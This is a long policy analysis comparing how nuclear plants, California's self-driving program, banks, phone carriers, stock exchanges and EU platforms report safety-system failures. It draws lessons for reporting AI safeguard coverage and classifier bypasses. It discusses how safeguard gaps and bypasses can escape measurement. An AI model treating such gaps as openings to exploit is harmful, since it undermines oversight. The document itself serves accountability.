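Plants report incidents separately from unavailability. Two federal rules, 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73, require plants to notify the NRC of certain events within hours and send written reports on certain events later. A backup pump that spends 3% of the year out of service for ordinary maintenance might never cause such an event, but the quarterly unavailability figure would include that time.

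### Counting the hours when nobody knew

Safety systems usually have two or more parallel sets of equipment, called *trains*, so that one can fail without disabling the system. The original indicator used this formula for each train:

Unavailability = (planned hours + unplanned hours + fault exposure hours) ÷ hours required

The figures covered the previous twelve quarters, and a system's score was the average unavailability of its trains. Planned unavailable hours were mostly for maintenance and testing. Unplanned hours ran from the discovery of a failure until the repair. *Fault exposure* hours were the time a train had been broken before anyone knew.

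A plant could sometimes date a failure exactly, for instance to a lightning strike. If it couldn't, it assumed the train had been broken for half the time since its last successful test. If that test had been 24 months earlier, the plant reported 12 months of fault exposure. The maximum was three years. This is a sensible estimate if the failure was equally likely to have happened at any point since the test. A February 2001 draft of the guideline on the NRC's website called it "improper" to assume the failure happened at the moment of discovery, because that ignores a potentially long period of unavailability.

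For example, a plant might have two emergency diesel generators, each required for all 26,280 hours in three years. If each spends 200 hours in planned maintenance and 60 in unplanned repairs, its unavailability is 260 ÷ 26,280, or 0.99%. If generator A then fails a routine test that it last passed 90 days earlier, the plant adds 1,080 fault exposure hours (half of the 90 days). This raises A's unavailability to 5.1% and the two-generator average to 3.0%. The white threshold is 2.5%, so one undetected failure moves the plant from green to white.

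The same method would work for an AI classifier. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on one product every 30 days, and a test finds that it has stopped blocking anything. Engineers fix it in four hours. If the developer counts only those four hours, the classifier's availability for a 90-day quarter is 99.8%. Adding 15 days of fault exposure, half the interval between tests, lowers it to 83.1%. With daily tests, the developer would have added only 12 hours, for an availability of 99.3%. The convention therefore gives developers a reason to test often, which is easy to do with a classifier.

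The averaging period also makes a big difference. The same 364 hours are 16.9% of a quarter but only 1.4% of three years. A three-year average is reasonable for a diesel generator that will run for decades, but few AI models stay in service that long.

AI developers would need the half-interval estimate less often than nuclear plants do. They can usually date a wrong setting from the record of the change, and they can match request logs to find when checks stopped. The estimate is most useful when a classifier keeps running but gets worse without a recorded change.

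Counting unavailable time from the last good test doesn't work for a safeguard that was never on. The classifiers had never run on Anthropic's feedback platforms, so there was no such test, and a fair rule would count from the first day of traffic. By contrast, if a train was unavailable for a long time because the plant had no adequate test for it, the nuclear draft treated this as an old design issue and left the hours out of the indicator. The NRC expected its inspectors to assess such cases. An AI rule with the same exclusion but no similar inspectors would miss the gaps that are most important to find.

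The nuclear rules also became more lenient in other ways. A plant could remove a large block of fault exposure hours after a year if it had fixed the cause and the NRC had finished its follow-up inspection. From January 2002, under the guideline's second revision, half-interval estimates no longer counted towards the score, and plants reported them in the comments instead. The plant in the example would have gone back to 0.99% and green, with the 1,080 hours noted in the comments, even though its generator would have been broken for just as long.

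### Why the NRC replaced the indicator

In April 2006, the NRC replaced its safety-system unavailability indicator with the Mitigating Systems Performance Index, which weights each failure by how much it adds to the risk of reactor core damage. The NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results for the Pilot Plants* (2005) explains the old indicator's flaws.

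One problem was that nearly all plants had the same thresholds, even though a pump that is vital at one plant may matter much less at another. The old indicator could also count one fault several times. In an example from the 2001 guideline, a three-hour outage in a cooling-water system disables a train in each of four safety systems, and the plant has to report three hours for each system.

Fault exposure hours were also a problem. The indicator used them as a rough substitute for unreliability, the chance that equipment fails when needed, but the estimate depended heavily on the test schedule. Plants also had to track the same equipment in three ways, because the NRC's indicator, another NRC rule and the industry's indicators all defined unavailability differently.

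The new index adds up changes in risk compared with a baseline. For a train's downtime, the calculation is roughly:

Added risk = core damage frequency × (importance ÷ normal unavailability) × increase in unavailability

*Core damage frequency* is the estimated yearly chance of an accident that damages the core. *Importance* is the share of that risk from accidents in which the train is out of service. The index has a similar term for unreliability.

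Suppose a plant's core damage frequency is 5 in 100,000 per year, and two pumps are each normally out of service 1% of the time. Pump A's downtime accounts for 2% of that risk and pump B's for 0.2%. If A's unavailability rises to 3%, the added risk is 0.00005 × (0.02 ÷ 0.01) × 0.02, or 2 in a million per year. The NRC's white threshold is 1 in a million, so A's downtime alone would turn the indicator white. The same increase for B adds 0.2 in a million and leaves the indicator green, whereas the old formula would have given the same result for both pumps.

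The calculation stopped including fault exposure hours. A 2002 draft definition from the NRC counted only the time needed to restore a train as unavailable, because the failure itself counted towards unreliability. The draft also excluded conditions that normal tests couldn't detect.

The NRC tried the index on 20 reactors before adopting it. Its reviewers found various data-entry errors, including failures that plants had counted twice, and the plants corrected most of them. The plants' risk models and the NRC's own models usually gave index values within a factor of three of each other. That is good agreement for such small probabilities, but a threefold difference could still move a plant across a threshold.

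The formula also needed adjusting. For some systems, a single failure beyond the expected number turned the indicator white, while for others even a very large number of similar failures would not have. The NRC's reviewers proposed capping the effect of one failure and limiting how many failures could occur without a white rating. They concluded that the index was a consistently better measure than plain unavailability, though their own office had developed the method.

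Changing the formula could change a plant's color even when its equipment was the same. Just before the switch, the NRC (2006) told the industry it expected some plants to move from green to white. Anyone comparing a plant's color in early 2006 with its color later that year would need to account for the new formula.

### Twenty-five years of mostly green

Indicators now rarely leave the green band. According to King, the average number leaving it each year was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. All the cases in the later period involved plant transients, which are disturbances such as emergency shutdowns. This implies that the safety-system index did not leave green at any plant during those ten years.

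Either the equipment has become very reliable or the index no longer distinguishes good plants from mediocre ones. There is decent evidence of real improvement. Events that could have led towards core damage fell by about 60% over 25 years, and emergency shutdowns since 2020 have occurred at roughly half the rate of the first five years, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024. Shutdowns are hard to hide or redefine, so they are a useful check on the other indicators.

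It's much harder to say how much of the improvement came from reporting. King credits better maintenance, added backup equipment and changes to plant design, among other things. Public indicators may have encouraged some of this work, but every plant joined the program at about the same time, so there are no non-reporting plants to compare them with.

The NRC also seems to have gotten few new warnings from the indicators in the later decade. It inspects plant transients individually, so it would have learned of the problems behind those non-green results without a quarterly figure. A green unavailability figure still has some value, because it shows that somebody measured the equipment and found it working.

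### What the indicators missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, acid from leaking coolant had eaten through the six-inch lid, probably over several years. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained at that spot, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant, and if the backup systems had then failed, a meltdown would probably have followed.

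The NRC had consistently rated the plant's operator a "good performer" while the corrosion was probably under way. The indicators evidently did not change that rating, possibly because none of them measured corrosion of the vessel lid. The closest one tracked coolant leakage, but only the *identified* leak rate, which covers leakage from known sources. It probably would not have included coolant seeping through cracks that nobody had found.

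Inspectors didn't prevent the problem either. The resident inspectors knew about acid deposits on the lid and clogged air monitors, but they didn't realize how serious these could be and didn't fully pass the information on. GAO found that the good rating had led to fewer inspections and fewer questions. Using favorable indicators to decide where to look less closely is dangerous because it makes problems the indicators don't cover even harder to find.

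Much of the corrosion may have happened before the Reactor Oversight Process began, so Davis-Besse is only partly a test of it. But the process had been running for nearly two years when the corrosion was found, and GAO judged it inadequate for detecting early signs of deteriorating safety. GAO recommended that the NRC develop further ways to detect those signs, and the NRC disagreed. However, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, senior managers endorsed all but two of the agency task force's 51 recommendations, which included improvements to the NRC's own processes.

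In *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit that has often criticized the NRC, rated the process better than the system it replaced. The process examines more areas of performance, and examines them more often. In principle, that should reveal a decline earlier, though only in the areas it covers.

### Fewer checks in 2025 and 2026

The NRC is now cutting back the inspections that supplement and verify the indicators. In July 2025, it told inspectors to aim for the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of the usual average. On March 25, 2026, the commissioners approved a larger set of cuts. Together with changes proposed for security inspections, these reduce routine inspection by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A typical two-reactor site would go from about 2,000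 inspection hours a year to roughly 1,250.

King had proposed an engineering inspection every year, but the commissioners went further than their staff and chose one every three years, according to the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the NRC also eliminated five procedures used by resident inspectors and moved their most important parts into other procedures.

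One of the five was the separate procedure for verifying indicator data. King argued that it had produced very few findings, that most of those concerned data handling, and that hardly any had changed how the NRC treated a plant. Inspectors also said that it took more time than its safety value justified. Those are fair reasons to spend less time on verification. But plants may have reported carefully partly because they expected a check, so their reporting could become less accurate without the procedure. The NRC has kept some verification within other inspections, and the resident inspectors remain.

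The NRC staff originally planned to improve the indicators first and then cut the inspections that better indicators would make unnecessary. They dropped the general overhaul of the indicators after deciding it would bring less benefit than expected. Plant operators had told them that the NRC could use existing plant data. The inspection cuts went ahead, and the staff will review the indicators case by case.

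It's too early to know whether safety will suffer. One NRC commissioner supported the changes but warned that "the devil will be in the details". A September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the agency had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its many reforms, including this one.

### What AI regulators would have to do without

The nuclear program started with standard equipment. Reactors of the same broad type have the same main safety systems, and their licenses largely settle when those systems must be ready. Even so, the rules needed constant interpretation. By November 2001, the numbered list of questions about the guideline had reached at least 282. One plant asked whether it had to count three power reductions it had made to clear zebra mussels from its cooling equipment. (Planned and anticipated ones didn't count.)

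AI safeguards vary much more than nuclear safety systems do. One company may block a request that another reroutes to a weaker model, and either may replace its classifier within months. A regulator could still define coverage the same way for every company, but comparisons between companies would be rough, and the regulator would need a quick way to settle disputes about what counts.

The lack of an agreed risk model is harder to fix. Nuclear engineers can estimate how much an extra 100 hours of pump downtime adds to the chance of core damage, and the NRC can check the answer with its own model. Nobody can do this reliably for a bioweapon classifier that misses 1% of its traffic, because the added risk depends on who sent that traffic and what they already knew. An AI rule would therefore have to start with something like the nuclear industry's first indicator and accept its main weakness,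 which is that it counts an hour of downtime the same on a trivial route as on a dangerous one. Separate figures for each safeguard and type of user would help. The NRC faced a milder version of this problem. It couldn't tie some indicators directly to risk data, so it set no yellow or red threshold for them.

The nuclear formula also assumes that equipment failures and emergencies occur independently. A broken backup generator is dangerous only if the plant happens to lose power before the repair. But attackers look for gaps in AI safeguards, so a gap of a few hours can be more dangerous than its share of the month suggests.

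AI regulators have no equivalent of resident inspectors, although staff from a few outside evaluators now work inside AI companies by agreement. Even an established agency like the NRC has difficulty finding inspectors, and it reported that seven of its resident offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025. An AI regulator would need people who could read serving logs and notice a missing platform, because access to the evidence isn't enough. The inspectors at Davis-Besse had access but didn't recognize what the evidence meant.

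## What did California's self-driving disengagement reports show?

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) tried public reporting of disengagements in self-driving cars. Companies did their own counting, and the definition was much looser than the long rulebook that nuclear plants follow, with federal inspectors on site, when they count unavailable hours. The published disengagement rates differed between companies by a factor of almost 10,000. In 2026 the DMV dropped the measure because it had decided that it revealed little about safety.

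### What companies had to report

California's reporting requirement dated from 2014 and applied to companies with permits to test autonomous vehicles on public roads, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). These companies had to report every *disengagement*, which the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when a failure of the technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For a car with no driver, it meant a deactivation that was necessary for someone's safety.

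Each annual report covered the period through the end of November and was due by January 1. For each disengagement, the company gave the type of road, whether a driver was present, who or what initiated it, and a plain-language description of the cause. It also reported how many miles each car had driven autonomously each month. The rule didn't require a rate, but journalists calculated one every year by dividing the miles by the disengagements.

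Whether safe operation "requires" a takeover is a matter of judgment. A test driver who grabs the wheel because a truck looks close may have prevented a crash or may just have been nervous. Even the California DMV has described the old rule more broadly than the regulation's text did. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 changes describes the rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions".

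The DMV enforced the requirement to file reports. The Robot Report noted that the agency was suspending the permit of one company, Pegasus Technology Holdings, for not submitting a report for 2023. But the same article explains that each company could decide what counted as a disengagement.

### From one mile to 60,000

Apple had 871.65 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2018, while Waymo, Google's sister company, had 0.09, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reports Self-Driving Car Disengagements to DMV, Earns Worst Rank* (2019). Digital Trends ranked General Motors' Cruise second. The 2020 figures come from Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, and Fortune (2021). The 2025 figures come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog.

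| Reporting year | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Waymo 11,017; Cruise 5,205; Apple 1.1 |
| 2020 | Waymo 29,945; Cruise 28,520; Apple 145 |
| 2025 | Zoox 60,682; Waymo 19,234; Nuro 646 |

Waymo's 2025 figure covers only what the company was still testing, which probably included its least finished work. Its commercial robotaxi service runs under a deployment permit, and companies didn't have to report disengagements under those permits. This is a likelier explanation for the last row than differences in safety. If the row were a safety ranking, Zoox would be three times as good as Waymo, based on 20 disengagements, and Waymo would be about a third worse than it was in 2020.

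A mile on an empty highway at noon is much easier to drive than a mile in central San Francisco, and The Robot Report mentioned calls to weight the data by difficulty. The published data didn't allow this. Companies gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so nobody could calculate separate rates for freeways and city streets.

### Apple's two ways of counting

Apple's very poor result for 2018 came mostly from its counting method. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019), Apple's cars drove 24,604 miles between April 2017 and June 2018, with 40,198 takeovers by drivers and 36,359 disengagements by the software, or about three per mile in total. From July 2018, Apple reported only "important disengagements", those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. It counted 28 of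 these in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles.

The disengagement rate improved about 6,000-fold when the method changed. The cars may have improved that summer, but not by nearly that much. The headline rate of one disengagement per 1.1 miles covered a year that included months of both methods, so it didn't describe either.

Apple's high early count partly reflected caution. The company told its drivers to take over whenever a car encountered something it couldn't yet handle, such as a construction zone or an emergency vehicle. A company that let its cars keep driving themselves in those situations would have reported fewer disengagements. Apple called the earlier count "over-inclusive" in its letter to the DMV, according to AppleInsider.

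Apple (2017) had asked the DMV to narrow its definition of a disengagement more than a year before Apple adopted a narrower definition itself. It complained that subjective elements in the rule led companies to report inconsistently, and that the resulting press coverage confused the public. It wanted to count only unexpected events in which the driver had to take control to prevent a crash or a traffic violation, which would have excluded planned tests, harmless software errors and takeovers at the driver's discretion.

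The complaint was fair, but Apple's proposed definition had the same weakness. Apple also objected to a draft requirement to describe what would have happened without each disengagement, because that "requires speculation about future events that have not occurred". Under Apple's own definition, somebody would still have to speculate about whether a crash would have followed. The company would have made that decision privately and reported only the events that qualified.

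Apple's later figures are also hard to interpret. It reported 64 disengagements in 7,544 miles in 2019 and 130 in 18,805 miles in 2020, or one every 118 and 145 miles. Fortune interpreted the change as suggesting that the technology had improved, but with so few events, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The 2019 rate looks about 100 times better than the 2018 rate of one disengagement per 1.1 miles, but 17 times worse when compared with the 2,005 miles between "important" disengagements.

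### Driving that stayed out of the reports

Companies also chose how much of their driving the rule covered. They didn't have to report tests in other states, on private roads or in simulation. They could leave out systems that a human must supervise at all times, which are those below Level 3 on the industry's automation scale.

Tesla is the best-known example of a company whose work on self-driving cars barely appeared in the disengagement reports. CBT News reported that Tesla had logged no autonomous test miles in California since 2019, and only 562 in total since 2016. Its customers drive far more than that with its driver-assistance software, but Tesla classes the software as Level 2, which the reports don't cover.

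Apple warned in its 2017 letter that the industry's definitions count a system supervised by a safety driver as Level 2, so a company could argue that its prototype needed no testing permit while a human was watching it. The 2026 rules partly close that gap. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines autonomous vehicles to include those designed "with the goal of" reaching Level 3 or above, and it lets the DMV classify a vehicle using any relevant information, including demonstrations and media reports.

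Total test mileage varied widely as companies joined and left the program. It rose from about 500,000 miles to 2.05 million in 2018, according to California DMV (2019). It later passed 9 million, then halved to 4.5 million in the year to November 2024, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). In that year, 20 permit holders did no testing on public roads, and nine companies left the program. A year later, the total was back above 9 million. A statewide disengagement rate would have shifted with the mix of companies testing, even if no company's cars had changed.

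### Whether the reports were worth having

By 2020 the companies were openly criticizing disengagements as a measure of technical progress. FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020), summarizing a Reuters report, said developers considered the measure neither relevant nor accurate. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), an independent commentary, called disengagements a "messy statistic" because teams report different things, but still concluded from the numbers that only Waymo and Cruise showed real capability.

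That conclusion was reasonable, because inconsistent counting may not explain the whole difference when one company reports thousands of miles between disengagements and another reports fewer than ten. Claims Journal (2020) pointed out that, despite the criticism, disengagement reporting provided the only standardized measure of the technology available to the US public. Consumer Watchdog defended the disengagement and crash reports as "a window into the state of self-driving technology", and used them to argue that the cars still needed a human driver.

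Trends within one company were more informative than comparisons between companies, provided the company kept counting the same way. Waymo (2019) reported that its disengagement rate had halved in a year, and Cruise's miles per disengagement rose more than fivefold between 2018 and 2020. Both companies had good reason to publicize progress, and readers could not independently check whether the drivers had simply become slower to intervene.

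The descriptions of causes varied in quality, though they could have been the most useful part of the reports. According to Government Fleet, Waymo attributed some disengagements in its 2018 report to problems detecting objects and a handful to reckless road users. It attributed many others to an "unwanted maneuver of the vehicle", which gives little indication of what went wrong, and Apple's descriptions were even vaguer.

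The DMV stated in its annual releases that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis", but few people heeded this. Consumer Watchdog claimed in a 2026 headline that Nuro, a partner of Uber, "could not go 700 miles without human intervention". Nuro averaged 646 miles between disengagements. If its disengagements came at random, about a third of its 700-mile stretches would have had none.

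### What replaced disengagements

The California DMV's April 2025 draft rules would have made disengagement reports monthly, according to Mondaq. The industry objected, and in December the DMV published a revision that dropped the reports. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the DMV accepted the companies' argument that the old reports contained too many routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The new rules took effect on April 28, 2026.

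California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what companies now submit:

- *System failures*: cases in which a human took over because a malfunction stopped the system from driving reliably. These apply to tests with a driver and to Level 3 cars on sale, which drive themselves but may ask a human to take over.
- *Immobilizations*: cases in which a driverless car gets stuck.
- *Hard braking during tests*: a drop in speed of at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph), at a deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more.
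- *Crashes, miles driven, and notices from police officers* who see a car break traffic law.

Companies report most of the test data monthly and most of the data on deployed cars quarterly. The mileage and immobilization reports cover commercial service, which the disengagement reports never did. SVLG, a Silicon Valley business group, welcomed the end of disengagement reporting but complained about the overall increase in the data companies must report. The DMV's memo to manufacturers specifies deadlines and file formats but contains no commitment to publish the data.

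Hard braking is the most objective of these measures because a car's sensors can detect it without human judgment. But the 35 mph cutoff excludes much of it. San Francisco's transport agency objected that most of the state's automated driving had taken place in the city, which has virtually no roads with speed limits that high (SFMTA, 2025). The DMV kept the cutoff, partly because it feared that reports of harmless braking would mislead the public.

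Other definitions still depend on the company's judgment. The draft counted a stuck car only if it was in an "active travel lane", and SFMTA asked who would decide what "active" means. SFMTA also warned that a car waiting 30 minutes for remote help might not count as stuck. The agency had asked for mileage by county and large city to compare safety in similar conditions, but the DMV left that out of the revised draft without explanation.

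Requiring companies to report system failures could revive Apple's old dispute over which takeovers count. If a car misjudges a cyclist while its hardware and software are running as designed, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned, so the driver's takeover doesn't count.

In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's cars from state freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The order followed incidents in which robotaxis drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). If a deployed robotaxi drives through a construction zone without stopping or hitting anything, there is no crash or immobilization to report, so the incident would appear in the new data only if a police officer saw it and issued a notice.

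### Consequences for a bypass rate

A disengagement usually means a safeguard worked, because the human driver stepped in when the car had trouble. The closest equivalent in AI is a classifier blocking a request. A bypass is more like the robotaxi in the construction zone, where the system carries on as if nothing were wrong. Disengagements are therefore easier to count than bypasses, yet California still couldn't get comparable numbers in more than a decade.

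One problem was that companies reported only the events that met their own definition. If Apple had published both its total and its "important" disengagements for the same miles, its change of method would have done little damage. An AI developer could similarly report all suspected bypasses, those its staff confirmed and those it rated serious, with the criteria for each. If it rated only 12 of 4,000 suspected cases serious, a regulator could ask to see a sample of the other 3,988.

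Total requests need to be broken down in the same way as bypasses. Suppose a developer knows of 30 bypasses in a billion requests, or 0.03 per million. If 29 of them occurred on an API that handles a tenth of the requests, the rate there is 0.29 per million, about 260 times the rate everywhere else. Readers couldn't calculate this difference from a report that listed bypasses by product but gave only total requests, just as they couldn't compare the rates for freeways and city streets from California's reports.

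A regulator who publishes bypass rates by company should also expect people to rank the companies, even with a disclaimer. Ranking them by classifier coverage would be tolerable if every company used the same formula and scope, but a ranking by known bypasses could put the developer that is best at detecting them at the bottom.

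## What do reporting rules for outages and content moderation show?

Banks, phone companies, stock exchanges and social media platforms have to report how well their systems work. The first three mostly report outages. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish error rates for their automated content moderation systems, which is closer to what a rule on AI safeguards would require. The first reports in a standard format came out in early 2026, and some of the published rates can't be right as they stand.

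### Banks that publish their uptime

European bank customers can let outside apps view their accounts or start payments from them. Many banks give these apps a separate connection, or *dedicated interface*. Banks have a motive to neglect it because the apps often compete with their own services. That is presumably why *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) makes them publish quarterly statistics on the availability and performance of both the dedicated interface and the one customers use directly. Anyone can then see if, for example, the apps' connection is down 2% of the time and the customers' connection 0.1%.

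The UK kept a version of the rule after leaving the EU. British banks send their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, a form listing each day's uptime, response times and share of requests that returned an error. OakNorth's *REP020 Quarterly statistics on availability and performance of dedicated interfaces* (2025) shows that the bank's customer interface had 100% uptime on eleven of the first twelve days of the quarter and 99.97% on the other, or about 26 seconds of downtime. Daily figures are worth the extra rows because a short outage can go unnoticed in a quarterly average.

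The EU regulation did not specify the period that the statistics should cover. A national authority asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) about this in January 2023, almost five years after the regulation came out, and EBA's *Period to be covered by statistics pursuant to Article 32(4)* (2023) gave the final answer that September. Formats also vary. BNY's *PSD2 Quarterly Statistics on Availability for Online and Dedicated Interfaces* (2026) consists of charts, with a note that the dedicated interface had no valid business activity to plot on its performance graphs, though an interface can be 100% available even if nobody uses it.

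These filings don't show whether publication made the interfaces more reliable. App companies can check the banks' figures, because they notice when an interface is down and have reason to complain. Someone whose request gets past a broken AI classifier just gets an answer, so an AI developer's coverage figures would need more outside checking than a bank's uptime figures. The pairing of two interfaces is still worth copying, for instance by reporting figures for a developer's own app alongside those for its API.

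### Why phone outage reports became secret

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, has required landline companies to report major outages since 1992. It was getting about 200 reports a year when, in FCC's *Disruptions to Communications* (2004), it extended the duty to wireless, cable and satellite companies and adopted a common measure of size:

User-minutes = length of the outage in minutes × number of users potentially affected

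A company must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes. An outage affecting 30,000 people for half an hour just qualifies, and so does one affecting 500 people for 30 hours. A 29-minute outage affecting a million people doesn't qualify, although it comes to 29 million user-minutes.

Some companies wanted to count blocked calls instead. The FCC refused because this would undercount the people at risk. Few people call at 3 a.m., but an earthquake is as likely then as at noon. The same reasoning applies to AI safeguards, where the number of people who could have used an unprotected route matters as well as the number of requests made through it. If a tenth of the 50,000 workers on Anthropic's feedback platforms had access at any one time, the gap there would have reached 900,000 user-minutes in three hours.

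The FCC also set a lower threshold for the most serious failures. If equipment that routes emergency calls can't process them for 30 minutes, the company must report the outage however few people it affects. An AI rule could similarly set a lower threshold for a bioweapon classifier than for a spam filter. A separate requirement to report outages caused by fires had produced only a few reports, mostly of very minor outages, and the FCC dropped it.

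The same 2004 decision made the reports confidential. After the September 11 attacks, the FCC was treating phone networks as possible targets, and outage reports describe where those networks fail. The FCC said it would share what it learned while keeping sensitive details from people who might use them for "hostile, or competitive, purposes". The Department of Homeland Security gets every electronic report immediately, in encrypted form, and can pass information to state regulators. Under the version of the rules in FCC (2012), the public could request a report, but the FCC presumed it confidential.

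An industry group had proposed a voluntary system instead. Homeland Security was willing to accept one given persuasive evidence that every carrier would take part fully and supply complete, accurate data. The FCC found no such evidence and concluded that only mandatory reporting would be reliable. AI developers' current disclosures would also fail Homeland Security's test, because some companies publish far more than others.

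*Separate Statement of Chairman Michael K. Powell* credits the earlier landline outage reports with identifying and correcting certain causes of disruptions. Powell chaired the FCC and was defending its new rule, so this isn't independent evidence, but the FCC did describe a plausible mechanism. Its staff analyzed the reports and gave detailed guidance to the industry's reliability committees, which used it to develop best practices. That process can continue when the reports are secret, but customers then can't use them to choose a more reliable phone company.

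### Stock exchanges and the quarterly list of small failures

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) collects reports of failures at stock exchanges, clearing agencies and some large trading platforms. The rule's text is in eCFR's *Regulation SCI* (2014), where SCI stands for "systems compliance and integrity". It covers three kinds of event:

- *Disruptions*, which interrupt or significantly degrade a system's normal operation.
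- *Intrusions*, which are unauthorized entries.
- *Compliance issues*, in which a system operates in a way that breaks securities law or the company's own rules.

When responsible staff have a reasonable basis to conclude that an event has occurred, the company must notify the SEC immediately and send a written account within 24 hours. It must then send updates until it has resolved the event, and then submit a final report that includes an estimate of anyone's losses.

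Reporting rules are lighter for events with little or no impact. The company keeps a record of each one and sends the SEC a summary of the disruptions and intrusions within 30 days of the end of the quarter. The company decides whether an impact is minor, as AI developers do with incidents in California. But if a company wrongly treats a disruption as minor, the SEC, unlike California, will still see it within about four months and can ask about it.

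The quarterly summary leaves out minor compliance issues, which companies only have to record. An AI classifier that never runs on a platform it was meant to cover is most like a compliance issue, because the system is working contrary to the company's own policy without having crashed or been broken into. A regulator who copied the SEC's summary could therefore miss the kind of gap that Anthropic had.

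The SEC's rules also set who must be told when a safeguard fails. Exchanges run surveillance systems to catch market manipulation, and these are probably finance's closest equivalent to an AI company's misuse monitors. When an ordinary trading system fails, the exchange must promptly tell the members that the failure may have affected, or all members if the event is major. When a surveillance system fails, the exchange must tell the SEC but not its members. The rule gives no reason for this exception, but a trader who knew that surveillance was off could exploit the outage. An exchange can also delay telling members about an intrusion if the news would compromise security, but it must document its reasons.

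Every year, companies must also have "objective personnel" with appropriate experience review their systems, and must send the results to the SEC and the board. They must test their defenses against hackers and assess their surveillance systems at least every three years. None of this produces a rate, and the SEC couldn't calculate availability from the quarterly summary, which describes events without requiring total running time or total transactions. Because the reports go to the SEC and to members, outsiders have little basis for judging whether exchanges have become more reliable.

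### Error rates for automated moderation

The DSA requires online services to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Most report once a year. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, report every six months and break the accuracy figures down by language. Micro and small companies are generally exempt.

At first, companies used different file formats and categories in their transparency reports. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a standard spreadsheet, common reporting periods and a two-month publication deadline. The first reports in this format, for the second half of 2025, were due at the end of February 2026. Days later, the Commission said in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that readers could now easily compare how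 many moderation decisions each platform made on subjects such as scams.

The error rates are another matter. The template asks for three measures:

- *Accuracy*: the share of all the system's decisions that were right.
- *Precision*: the share of flagged items that really broke the rules.
- *Recall*: the share of rule-breaking items that the system flagged.

Recall is the most relevant to AI safeguards because it shows how much gets through. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from the eight largest social media platforms, including these:

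| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, although its system misses almost half of the rule-breaking content. YouTube's system is nearly 99% accurate on user content but misses almost all of the content that breaks the rules. Accuracy can be this high despite the misses when violations are rare. If YouTube's three figures describe the same million items, about 10,800 of them broke the rules, and the system flagged 19 items, 16 of them correctly. A system that never flagged anything would have the same accuracy to one decimal place. An AI company could report equally high accuracy for a bioweapon classifier that caught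 nothing, since almost nobody asks about bioweapons.

YouTube's reported recall of 0.15% is also hard to believe. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative in those six months, nearly all of them after automated detection. If those actions covered only 0.15% of violations, there would have been about 20 billion violations. YouTube probably measured recall in a way that doesn't match the ordinary definition.

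Snapchat reported 95% recall, 94% precision and 84% accuracy, but these figures can't all come from the same set of items. Out of every 100 items that break the rules, a system with 95% recall catches 95 and misses 5. At 94% precision, it also wrongly flags about 6 others. That makes about 11 errors among at least 106 items, so accuracy should be at least about 89%. Snapchat may have averaged results from several systems or used different samples for different measures.

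The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what the other platforms tested. For every 1,000 rule-breaking items, TikTok's figures imply 62 misses and 23 false flags, or 85 errors. At 91.8% accuracy, those errors were 8.2% of all items, so the total was about 1,037, of which 96% broke the rules. In YouTube's sample of user content, only about 1% did. If the figures are consistent, TikTok tested its system almost entirely on rule-breaking content, perhaps because something had already flagged it. Accuracy figures from such different samples can't be compared, even though they appear in the same cell of the template, so an AI rule would have to specify the test sample as well as the formula.

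The breakdown by language is also incomplete. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave them by neither language nor country.

### Checking the reports against individual decisions

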